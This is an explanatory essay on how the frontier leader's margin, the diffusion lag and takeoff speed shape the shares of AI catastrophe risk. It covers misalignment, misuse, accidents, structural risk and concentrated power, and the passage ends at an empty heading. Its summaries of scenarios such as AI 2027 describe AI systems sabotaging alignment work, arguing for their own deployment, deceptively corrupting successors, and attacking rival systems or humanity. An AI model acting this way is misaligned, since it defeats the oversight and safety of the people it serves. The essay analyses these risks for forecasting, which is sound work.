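# How the leader's margin and the spread of AI capabilities affect the balance of AI risks

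## What are the leader's margin, the diffusion lag and risk shares?

Artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and forecasters disagree about which is most likely. Some worry most about AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Others expect the worst harm from people who use obedient systems as weapons, or from competitive pressure on companies and governments. Much of this disagreement stems from an older one about how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The leader's margin and the diffusion lag may predict the balance of risks as well as that speed does, or better. The leader's margin is how far the most capable developer is ahead of the second. The diffusion lag is the time a new capability takes to spread from its first owner to a wider group, such as rival companies or the general public.

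### Four sources of catastrophe

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of advanced AI mostly by who, if anyone, intends the harm.

In misuse, a person tells an AI system to do harm that its developer did not want. The standard example, also used in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), is a terrorist group that uses AI to create a deadly pathogen.

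In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The informal July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* retells one such story from the scenario *AI 2027*. In that story, each AI agent helps build the next, until one deceptively makes its successor even less faithful to human wishes than it is, and people lose control.

Accidents can happen without bad intent by any person or AI. Shah and colleagues, who call them mistakes, give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A catastrophic version would cut off a whole continent's electricity for months. They think harm on that scale is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary engineering practices such as testing work well when no adversary is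 trying to defeat them.

The remaining causes are structural. They lead to harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards could have prevented. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) give a nuclear example in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Deterrence works because each side can still strike back after a surprise attack. If AI makes it much easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wants peace. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems.

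These sources of risk can be hard to separate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which at first looked like a failure of the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. Whether the crash counts as an accident or a structural failure depends on how far back one traces its causes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat both accidents and racing as amplifiers of other risks, so a forecaster who adopted their scheme would assign accidents no separate share of the risk.

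### Where concentrated power belongs

Concentrated power is the hardest outcome to classify. It means that a few people make all the important decisions through their control of AI. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with a fictional scenario. In 2029 a company named Apex AI automates AI research. The US government fears that China will overtake it and puts all American AI development under one council, where Apex secures three of the nine seats. By 2035 the systems of Apex and one other company draft most of the council's proposals and filter what its members learn, and the executives could take control outright but have no need to.

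A story like this fits best under structural causes, because automation and fear of a rival drive most of what happens in it. Grey and Segerie accordingly list concentrated power among what they call systemic risks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) classifies a related case as misuse. In that case, a group gains control of an obedient artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work) and uses it to dominate the world.

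Other writers list concentrated power separately, for two good reasons. The first is that it can fall outside both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that goes against the developer's intent, so neither category covers a developer who seizes power with a system that does exactly what the developer wants.

The other reason is that the remedies conflict. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up* describes a trade-off between restricting access to powerful models, which helps against misuse, and spreading access, which helps against concentrated power. 80,000 Hours concedes that a world with a single AI developer would have less racing and less danger from bioweapons. So a forecast with one number for all structural causes can hide a large change. For example, a monopoly would end the race but complete the concentration of power, and the sum of the two risks might hardly change.

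### Risk shares

People in the field use the shorthand p(doom) for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A risk share is the fraction of such a total that comes from one source. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of a catastrophe from source *i*, its share is

*s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄).

Here is an example with invented numbers. World B differs from World A in that dangerous capabilities reach more people and rivals race harder.

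| Source | World A: probability | World A: share | World B: probability | World B: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 6% | 60% | 6% | 40% |
| Misuse | 2% | 20% | 5% | 33% |
| Accident | 1% | 10% | 1% | 7% |
| Structural | 1% | 10% | 3% | 20% |
| Total | 10% | 100% | 15% | 100% |

Misalignment's share drops from 60% to 40%, yet people in World B face the same danger from misaligned AI as people in World A, plus more danger from everything else. Even if misalignment were somewhat more likely in World B, with a probability of 7%, its share would still drop to 44%. A falling share therefore doesn't mean that a problem is going away or deserves less work.

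Any such number relies on guesses about both the total risk and its parts. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The shares also depend on the severity threshold. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. An engineered pandemic might easily be catastrophic without being existential, in which case misuse would have a larger share of catastrophic risk than of existential risk.

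The overlap between sources is the most awkward of the three. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and they mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the laboratory. A forecaster can add the four probabilities only if he or she counts each catastrophe under only one source. That requires a rule, such as choosing the cause without which the catastrophe would most clearly not have happened. Even such a rule may fail, because many moderate problems could add up to a disaster with no single cause. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* calls this a "hot mess", and its author guesses that if things go badly, they will go this way. A forecaster who agrees should put a large share on mixtures and distrust small differences between the single sources.

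### Takeoff speed and polarity

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he distinguished slow takeoffs of decades or centuries, moderate ones of months or years, and fast ones of minutes to days. His model is a single equation:

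rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort going into further gains. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The guide's author did not find the argument convincing, particularly the step that takes an AI project from human level to crossover.

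The equation describes one system and leaves out its rivals. Two developers could follow the same steep curve a week or three years apart, and the world would look very different in the two cases.

Polarity refers to whether one actor holds the most powerful AI (a unipolar outcome) or several do (a multipolar outcome). A unipolar outcome becomes permanent most easily if the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition if the leader chooses. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) ran an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on this subject, and readers argued over whether the United States had such an advantage when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing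 a few cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the country would have struggled to. The exchange doesn't settle whether the United States had a decisive advantage, but it shows why the term needs to be kept separate from a lead, since the power a lead confers depends on how much damage opponents can absorb and how many people the leader needs.

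### The leader's margin and the diffusion lag

The leader's margin and the diffusion lag both start from the frontier, which is the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not. The leader's margin is the gap between the best developer and the second best. The diffusion lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when a specified wider group has it. Specifying the group matters because the lag can differ greatly between a rival laboratory, paying customers and everyone with a computer.

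The widest of these groups gains a capability when someone publishes an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the protections against misuse that Shah and colleagues list then stop working, because a company can watch for suspicious requests, vet its users and guard the weights only while the model stays on computers it controls.

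Suppose one laboratory's model becomes able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus in January. A second laboratory's model can do this in March, and in August a third company publishes the weights of a model that can do the same. The leader's margin is two months, and the lag to open weights is seven months.

The two-month margin mainly affects how the leader itself behaves. The leader can delay its next model by six weeks for extra safety tests and still be ahead, but after a ten-week delay it has probably lost first place. The margin therefore matters for misalignment, because it limits how long a developer can spend on safety without losing its lead. It also affects concentrated power, because it determines how long one company alone has the capability. 80,000 Hours worries that if the first company to automate AI research starts far enough ahead, its rivals may never catch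 up.

The seven months matter mainly for misuse. Until August, an attacker has to get past a company's refusals and monitoring or steal the weights, but after that they only need to download the model and run it on suitable hardware. Vaccine makers and the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA have only those seven months to prepare. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* describes restrictions on dangerous biological questions as a way to buy time for stronger defences, because open models will eventually have the knowledge anyway.

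Either the leader's margin or the open-weight lag can change without the other. If the third company publishes in April, the lag falls from seven months to three and the margin stays at two months. If instead the second laboratory does not reach the capability until July, the margin triples and the public gets the capability no later. But as long as the leader's weights stay private, the lag cannot be shorter than the margin, because whoever publishes a matching model has also caught up.

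### Months, points and chips

Months are the most natural unit for a lead, but nobody observes a lead in months directly, so analysts first need a scale of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score for each AI model. The pseudonymous newsletter essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) explains that a statistical model gives each test a difficulty, which is the capability an AI model needs to score 50% on it, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The statistical model then finds the capability that best accounts for all of an AI model's scores.

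Converting a gap in points into a gap in months requires dividing it by a rate of progress. A five-point gap equals four months of work for a developer that gains 15 points a year, and two months for one that gains 30.

Neither unit measures computing power. Two laboratories could have equally good models while one has ten times the computing power and so runs roughly ten times as many copies. The lead in months would be zero despite a compute ratio of ten. The ratio may be the better measure for military or economic competition. It may also matter for misuse, since defenders with far more computing power than attackers might stay safe even after a capability has spread.

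The size of the gap also depends on the direction of measurement. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead and has been gaining 20 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The leader passed the follower's current level six months ago, and the follower will need ten months to reach the leader's. The two gaps are equal only if the follower takes as long as the leader did to make the same gain.

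The backward gap is more reliable because it measures events that have already happened. The forward gap is a forecast, and it could be wrong if a follower learns to copy well, for instance by distillation (training on another model's outputs). But a public health agency needs the forward gap if it wants to know when today's most dangerous capability will be available to everyone.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is four to five months behind looking backward and roughly nine to eleven months behind looking forward. The forward-looking figures are in effect predicted diffusion lags for one level of capability. They count from the April launch of the American model Mythos Preview, so about three of those months had already passed by July. The starting date is debatable,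 because employees of Anthropic, the model's developer, had access to a version of it in February. Counting from when the model first existed would add about six weeks.

### A testable form of the question

The central question is how much takeoff speed adds to a forecast of risk shares that already accounts for the leader's margin and the diffusion lag.

Researchers can test this claim with forecasters' estimates and formal models, since there is no record of past catastrophes to check it against. A forecaster could estimate misalignment's share of the risk in a world with a two-month margin, a seven-month lag to open weights and a three-year takeoff, then estimate it again with only the takeoff changed, to three months. If the share rises from 40% to 43%, takeoff speed adds little, but a rise to 70% would mean that takeoff speed still accounts for most of the difference and would seriously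 weaken the case for lead and lag. The comparison also needs the reverse test, in which takeoff speed stays fixed and the lag grows from seven months to three years.

Whether the lead is measured in months or in points can decide the result. During a takeoff at 150 points a year, a lead of five points lasts 12 days, whereas at 15 points a year it lasts four months. Holding the lead constant in months while speeding up the takeoff therefore makes the leader far more powerful relative to its rivals. Someone who does this will attribute to takeoff speed an effect that is partly due to the larger lead. A fair test would be run twice, once with the lead fixed in months and once with it fixed in points.

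A fast takeoff might itself create a large lead, so takeoff speed could be an important cause even if it adds little to a prediction once the lead is known. It may also have effects that do not depend on rivals. Shah and colleagues point out that accelerating research would leave very little calendar time to notice and react to problems, and a developer with no competitors would face that difficulty too.

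## Why might lead and lag matter more than takeoff speed?

Most catastrophes would depend partly on what AI capabilities other actors have at the time, such as whether a rival is close enough to overtake a leader that slows down to be careful, or how many people can download a dangerous model. The leader's margin and the diffusion lag measure these conditions directly, whereas takeoff speed does not. This is a good reason to expect them to predict the balance of risks, though that reason is much stronger for some sources of risk than for others.

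### Misalignment and the time a lead buys

A larger lead gives a cautious developer longer to stop and work on safety before it loses first place. How much longer depends on how the follower makes progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works this out for a leader that halts completely while a follower carries on. Each month the follower gains a fixed amount *a* from its own research, and it closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap by picking up the leader's ideas. If the gap is *G* when the leader halts, the follower draws level after

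(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

A follower that catches up by copying the leader slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy, so the leader can stop for longer than its lead in months. In Gan's main example, the lead is six months and the stop is twelve. Gan took both numbers as inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence about real laboratories. The more useful result is that a follower also six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader and no copying, catches up in 4.4 months. A lead in months is therefore a poor guide to how long the leader can stop unless one also knows how the follower is keeping up.

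The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader just enough to keep its monthly risk under a ceiling. If we ignore the follower, the rule cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. When the follower is racing, the rule raises the chance that either developer causes a catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late and the follower catches up just when the systems are most dangerous. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but the mechanism is plausible.

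All of this assumes that extra months help. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on superintelligence, argues that researchers currently have almost no chance of success, so it makes no difference who wins the race. On that view, a six-month lead does almost nothing for safety.

### Concentrated power and the ability to resist

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a model in which takeoff speed drops out altogether. They imagine two power-seeking AI systems, the second of which begins its takeoff *L* months after the first. Takeoff lasts *T* months for both and ends when a system can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The first system then needs *A* months to attack, and the second needs *D* months to defend itself. The first can strike at time *T* + *A*, and the second is safe from time *L* + *T* + *D*.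 The first system wins if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D*.

In one example, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, with some random variation in each. The chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. If the attack and defence times stay the same, the leader becomes more likely than not to win once the average lag exceeds 27.

The same arithmetic applies equally to a company or government with obedient systems. It also applies to a misaligned system, which could use a large lead to disable everyone else before anything could stop it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several competing systems would be safer than one. If only a tenth of such systems shared human values, a single winner would have a one-in-ten chance of sharing them, whereas a large population would include some allies. They concede that a long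 war between the systems might kill human bystanders.

*T* cancels only if takeoff speed does not affect the other three quantities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that more advanced systems would attack and defend faster. Suppose a steeper takeoff produces a system that needs 5 units to attack instead of 30, while the follower is still 15 units behind. The leader then wins easily, partly because the takeoff was faster.

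### Misuse and the number of holders

The lag before a capability reaches a wide group matters for misuse because it determines how many people hold the capability at a given time. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of using it for mass murder, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then 0.5% with five holders and 63% with a thousand. The real increase would probably be steeper, since the first five holders would be large organisations whose staff can watch each other, and the next thousand would include people who want to do harm.

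The lag also determines how long defenders have to prepare before a capability reaches the public, a head start called the adaptation buffer. If they need 18 months to develop a vaccine and tighten DNA screening, and the capability reaches the public after seven, the public is exposed for 11 months. A two-year lag would leave no period of exposure. The leader's margin has little effect on how long the public is exposed.

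### Accidents, racing and war

Whether takeoff lasts one year or ten, close rivals make accidents more likely because a developer that spends time on testing risks falling behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a race to the bottom on safety practices for this reason.

A government that expects its rival to pull far ahead in AI may also prefer to fight now. Rendall and colleagues draw here on the old idea in international relations that countries fight when they fear a shift in power. The risk depends on the lead that governments expect, which they could easily misjudge because AI capability is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Espionage or countermeasures might keep any real advantage small or brief, but Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states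 quick to attack.

Sarah Kreps is more hopeful, arguing in a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could strengthen strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite her, among others, for the idea that AGI could reduce conflict because it might be less prone to the emotions and misjudgements that distort human decisions. If so, a period of near-equality between great powers might be safest if it is short, and faster development would help.

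### Bostrom's reply

The best reply to the case for lead and lag comes from chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which predates all of these models. Bostrom asks there whether the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, starting with the gaps between rivals in past technology races. He looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The second country was about 49 months behind on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellite launch, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The followers often had help from spies and public information.

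Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. That is longer than a takeoff of days or weeks, so in a fast takeoff the first project would almost certainly finish before any other began. It is shorter than a takeoff of decades, in which several projects would go through takeoff at the same time. Although six Cold War cases are thin evidence, and each lag ends at the follower's first success, which could come long before it had comparable forces, the argument needs only a rough range.

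The relevant quantity on this view is *L*/*T*, the lead divided by the length of the takeoff. If the lead is six months and takeoff lasts three, the leader finishes at month 3 and the follower does not start until month 6. If takeoff lasts 36 months, the follower starts when the leader still has 30 months to go. The table below adds three cases in which takeoff lasts a year and only the lead changes. In every case, both developers take the same path.

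| Lead *L* | Takeoff *T* | *L*/*T* | Time both are in takeoff | Follower's position when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 | None | 3 months from starting |
| 6 months | 36 months | 0.17 | 30 months | 6 months from finishing |
| 1 month | 12 months | 0.08 | 11 months | 1 month from finishing |
| 6 months | 12 months | 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months from finishing |
| 18 months | 12 months | 1.5 | None | 6 months from starting |

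Doubling *L* has exactly the same effect on the ratio as halving *T*, so changing the lead can matter as much as changing the speed. The better predictor is the one that varies more across the futures a forecaster takes seriously. Bostrom's six lags differ by a factor of 60. According to Gan, published forecasts from the AI Futures Model for a comparable stretch of progress have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, a factor of about 20 from the lowest median to the highest 90th percentile. These figures don't clearly show which variable predicts better, and Bostrom's lags probably exaggerate the uncertainty about AI because they come from such different technologies. A forecaster who is confident that AI leads will stay at a few months should expect most of the variation in the ratio to come from takeoff speed.

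The ratio also doesn't account for the shape of the takeoff. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the lead is six months, so *L*/*T* is only 0.5. But each project takes nine months to go from human level to crossover and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. The six-month lead is therefore twice as long as the steepest part of the takeoff, and the follower reaches crossover three months after the leader has finished. Gan's 18-month takeoff has a similar shape, with half the gain in capability in the last three months. A rival on the same path six months later would have made less than a third of the total gain when the leader finished.

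Even a smooth takeoff might let a modest lead become decisive. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) starts from a forecast that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He claims, while admitting he is no historian, that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all its rivals, so his comparison shows what such a lead might do but not whether anyone could get one. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), also thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of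 mere months could be decisive".

### Strength and time

Bostrom's argument and the model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure different things, so they need not conflict, even though takeoff speed is central to the first and absent from the second. If both developers follow the same path, the leader is the only one with finished systems for exactly *L* months, however long takeoff lasts. The takeoff length *T* affects how strong the follower is during those months. With a six-month lead and a three-month takeoff, the follower's systems do not begin to take off until halfway through them. With the same lead and a 36-month takeoff, the follower's systems are nearly as good as the leader's from the start of those months.

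A leader therefore needs a large *L*/*T* to be overwhelmingly stronger, and a large enough *L* to use its strength before the follower finishes. The second requirement could be hard to meet. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a decisive advantage may require a very wide gap, such as a system at capability level 30 facing one at level 15, and that military strength depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones. If factories need two years to build those weapons, a six-month lead is too short at any takeoff speed. But cyberattacks or the sabotage of a rival's data centres might take days. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) scores the winner's advantage from 0 to 1, based partly on how fast winning the race leads to military power. For the risk of concentrated power, the claim that takeoff speed adds little is therefore weak, and *L*/*T* is a better guide than *L* unless attacks are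 slow.

Misalignment risk depends on the sum of takeoff length (*T*) and lead (*L*) as well as their ratio, because a leader willing to use up its whole lead has roughly *T* + *L* months for safety research before it finishes. A leader with a two-month lead in a 36-month takeoff has 38 months, while one with a six-month lead in a three-month takeoff has nine. The first has about four times as long, even though its lead is a third the size. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that if progress runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the AI systems of each capability level for safety work before better ones replace them. Takeoff speed matters more than the lead in long takeoffs, but the lead matters most in short ones, where it may provide most of the available time.

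In Gan's model, too, a given lead reduces risk less when the takeoff is longer. With a six-month lead, the leader's best pause reduces the total chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% in an 18-month takeoff, but only from 87% to 49% in a 36-month takeoff. These results are not evidence that slow takeoffs are more dangerous, because Gan set the leader's own risk at full speed to 75% in both versions. A test of the direct effect of speed would have to let that risk vary with the length of the takeoff.

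The argument that takeoff speed matters less is strongest for misuse. Whether takeoff lasts three months or three years, the length of the public's exposure is the defenders' preparation time minus the diffusion lag. Speed matters only if it changes one of those two quantities or the number of threats, which it might well do. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI researchers to compress decades of scientific progress into years or months. If biology advanced ten times as fast, almost six years' worth of new dangers would emerge during a seven-month lag. AI would help the defenders too, but laws and institutions change slowly, and *Against racing to AGI* questions whether anyone can speed them up at will.

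The risk of accidents depends mainly on how the lead compares with the time that proper testing takes. A six-week test uses up six weeks of lead at any takeoff speed. A fast takeoff does make coming second worse, since six weeks then corresponds to a larger difference in capability, so speed adds to the existing pressure to cut testing short. The danger of a preventive war depends more on *L*/*T*, because governments fear a rival that becomes overwhelmingly strong before they can respond.

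### Does a faster takeoff widen the lead?

So far *L* and *T* have varied independently, but Kokotajlo gives a reason to expect longer leads in faster takeoffs. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which will not work 10 or 100 times faster just because research does. Followers would learn the leader's secrets at about today's pace while the leader discovers new ones much faster. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. In a three-month takeoff, the leader might also finish before releasing anything its rivals could copy.

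A very large gap may make copying harder, because a distant follower might lack the knowledge or equipment to use the leader's latest advances. Bostrom compares the follower to a racing cyclist who falls so far behind that the riders in front no longer shelter him from the wind. Gan assumes the opposite. In Gan's model, the follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, so it copies fastest when it is furthest behind. If Bostrom is right, models like Gan's overstate how quickly a distant follower catches up, and a fast takeoff would create lasting leads.

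*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that leads don't last, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 matched the performance of OpenAI's o1 model at a small fraction of the usual training cost. This is good evidence about copying at the pace of early 2025, when people still did most AI research, but much weaker evidence about a takeoff in which the leader's systems do the research and the leader keeps the results private.

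One successful theft of a model's weights could wipe out most of a lead at any takeoff speed, because the thief would not need to repeat the research. The thief would still need the chips and skill to run the model and improve it. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* reported that people generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. It argued that reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. If a takeoff began with security still at level two or three and lasted only three months, the leader might end up far ahead of rival companies but barely ahead of a government willing to steal.

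## What happens when speed and concentration come apart?

People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect a single leader too, since the first project could finish before a second has properly started. Those who expect a slow takeoff tend to expect many leaders, because rivals would have years to copy. This pairing makes it hard to tell whether speed or concentration predicts the risks. A forecaster who knows only that takeoff will be fast and one who knows only that a single project is far ahead will both predict a takeover, either by that project's AI or by the people who control it. Their forecasts differ only if a fast takeoff has many leaders or a slow takeoff has one.

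| Takeoff | Frontier | What it might look like | Leading risk source | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | One leader | One laboratory reaches superintelligence within months, with nobody close | Misalignment, then concentrated power | Cannot tell, as both give the same forecast |
| Fast | Several leaders | Three laboratories get there within weeks of each other | Misalignment, then war | Speed |
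| Slow | One leader | One government stays ahead for a decade or more through chips, law or secrecy | Concentrated power, then war | Concentration |
| Slow | Several leaders | Many companies and countries improve gradually, and open models follow | Misuse, then racing | Cannot tell, as both give the same forecast |

The leading sources are judgements. Anyone who thinks alignment will be easy should move misalignment down in both fast rows.

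### Fast takeoff with several leaders

Laboratories that share methods, staff and hardware could easily reach the same threshold within weeks of each other. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, engineers at the fictional American leader, OpenBrain, go to parties and share houses with people from rival companies, and many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. One Taiwanese manufacturer makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Even so, the scenario puts the other American companies three to nine months behind. A later variant, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals that are only one month behind going into 2027, because several companies seemed to be competing closely for the lead at the start of 2026.

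OpenBrain's most important rival in *AI 2027* is DeepCent, a Chinese company. DeepCent starts about six months behind, and then Chinese spies steal the weights of an OpenBrain model. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. Its AI systems speed up its algorithmic research by a factor of 10, a level OpenBrain reached in June. OpenBrain's speedup is now a factor of 25. DeepCent also has only half as much computing power as OpenBrain, so it would probably need more than two months to reach OpenBrain's current level.

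In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The team wants to suspend Agent-4. Opponents argue that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide, and the scenario splits into two endings.

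In the race ending, OpenBrain continues, and its AI cites competition with China to argue for its own deployment throughout the government and military. Once the AI has enough robots to do without people, it kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. Researchers shut down Agent-4, return to systems that reason in readable English, and eventually build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and it agrees to cooperate in return for some resources in deep space.

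Both endings of AI 2027 start from the same takeoff and the same two-month lead, so neither speed nor the size of the lead determines which one happens. That depends on one vote in a committee of ten. The endings are weak evidence about probabilities, though, because the race ending was written first and the other came from looking for a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises. The scenario is more useful for showing that the rival is part of the argument against stopping at every stage. DeepCent's leaders face the same pressure, since they suspect that their own system is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind.

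The other sources of risk play a minor part. Outside evaluators train a cheaper OpenBrain model on public data about biological weapons and find it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. This causes no harm, because the model stays on the company's servers and resists attempts to get around its refusals. Accidents hardly feature. War comes closer to happening, as the Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres and hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan.

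When takeoff is fast but several developers are at the frontier, speed predicts the leading source of risk better than concentration does. In a takeoff of a few months, the weights may never reach the public, which would make misuse less of a risk than one would expect from the number of developers. The small margin between developers still makes misalignment more likely than a large one would. If each of three laboratories had an independent 20% chance of building a misaligned superintelligence, the chance that at least one would do so is 49%. Shared methods would make the laboratories more likely to fail together. If they always failed together, the chance would fall to 20%, but a failure would leave no aligned system to resist the misaligned ones.

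### One superintelligence or many?

Several laboratories might finish at nearly the same time and still leave only one surviving AI, if the first AI disables the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define the polarity problem as the question of how likely a single AI is to end up in control, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI exists. In their basic model, the first system wins if its attack takes less time than the second system's lag and defence combined (*A* < *L* + *D*).

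A rough estimate from this model needs only guesses about which of the three times is longest. The first system is certain to win if *L* is greater than *A*, because it strikes before the second has finished its takeoff, or if *D* is greater than *A*, because even a rival that started at the same moment would not be ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects lags of months, attacks and defences that take days, and defences about twice as quick as attacks. With plausible weights on the six possible orderings, that person should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more, compared with about 0.3% in their example with slow attacks. The model therefore doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on how the lag compares with the time an attack takes.

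Research on computer security offers limited evidence about the balance between attack and defence. When both sides spend little, attackers have the advantage. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's software, the flaws are probably different, so the attacker can get in through the one the defender missed. A defender that spends enough to find and fix nearly all the flaws can keep the attacker out. A superintelligence might be able to search that thoroughly, but the second superintelligence to be built would need time to do so before the first one attacked.

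The first system must also want to attack. Suppose it values victory at *W*, a failed attack at *F* and leaving its rival alone at *N*, and it thinks an attack would succeed with probability *p*. It attacks when

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, which is the same as *p* > (*N* − *F*)/(*W* − *F*).

With invented values of 100 for victory, 20 for peace and 10 for failure, an 11% chance of success is enough to justify an attack by the system. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to −300, the system needs an 80% chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that attackers should almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

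More rivals make a single winner less likely. An attacker with an independent 90% chance of beating each opponent has an 81% chance of beating two and a 59% chance of beating five. A system that does not know whether it finished first also has more reason to defend itself, since a rival may already be preparing to strike. A fast takeoff in several secretive laboratories would create both several rivals and this uncertainty, so many superintelligences might survive even though each would prefer to be alone.

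The argument depends largely on the premise that the systems will not bargain. Fighting is wasteful, and two rational opponents should normally prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the systems would have reasons to lie about their abilities, and that the stronger one could take a concession and attack anyway. This reply holds for strangers who cannot inspect each other, but it applies less well to AI systems if they can examine each other's code or jointly build an enforcer that both trust. One reader in the discussion of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* expected a similar arrangement, in which a system named Consensus-1 enforces a treaty through a robot police force.

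A bargain like that would keep the outcome multipolar but might not help people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that humanity could join a coalition of superintelligences, much as small states gain influence through alliances. In tentatively preferring many systems, they also assume that a large population would include some that share human values. If all the laboratories use the same flawed training method, it might include none.

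Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model also assumes that timing alone decides the contest. They accept that if success depends partly on relative strength, as it does in most wars, the steepness of the takeoff matters again. Their model is most convincing for a sudden cyberattack that either works completely or fails, and is a poor guide to a long struggle over factories and territory.

### Slow takeoff with one leader

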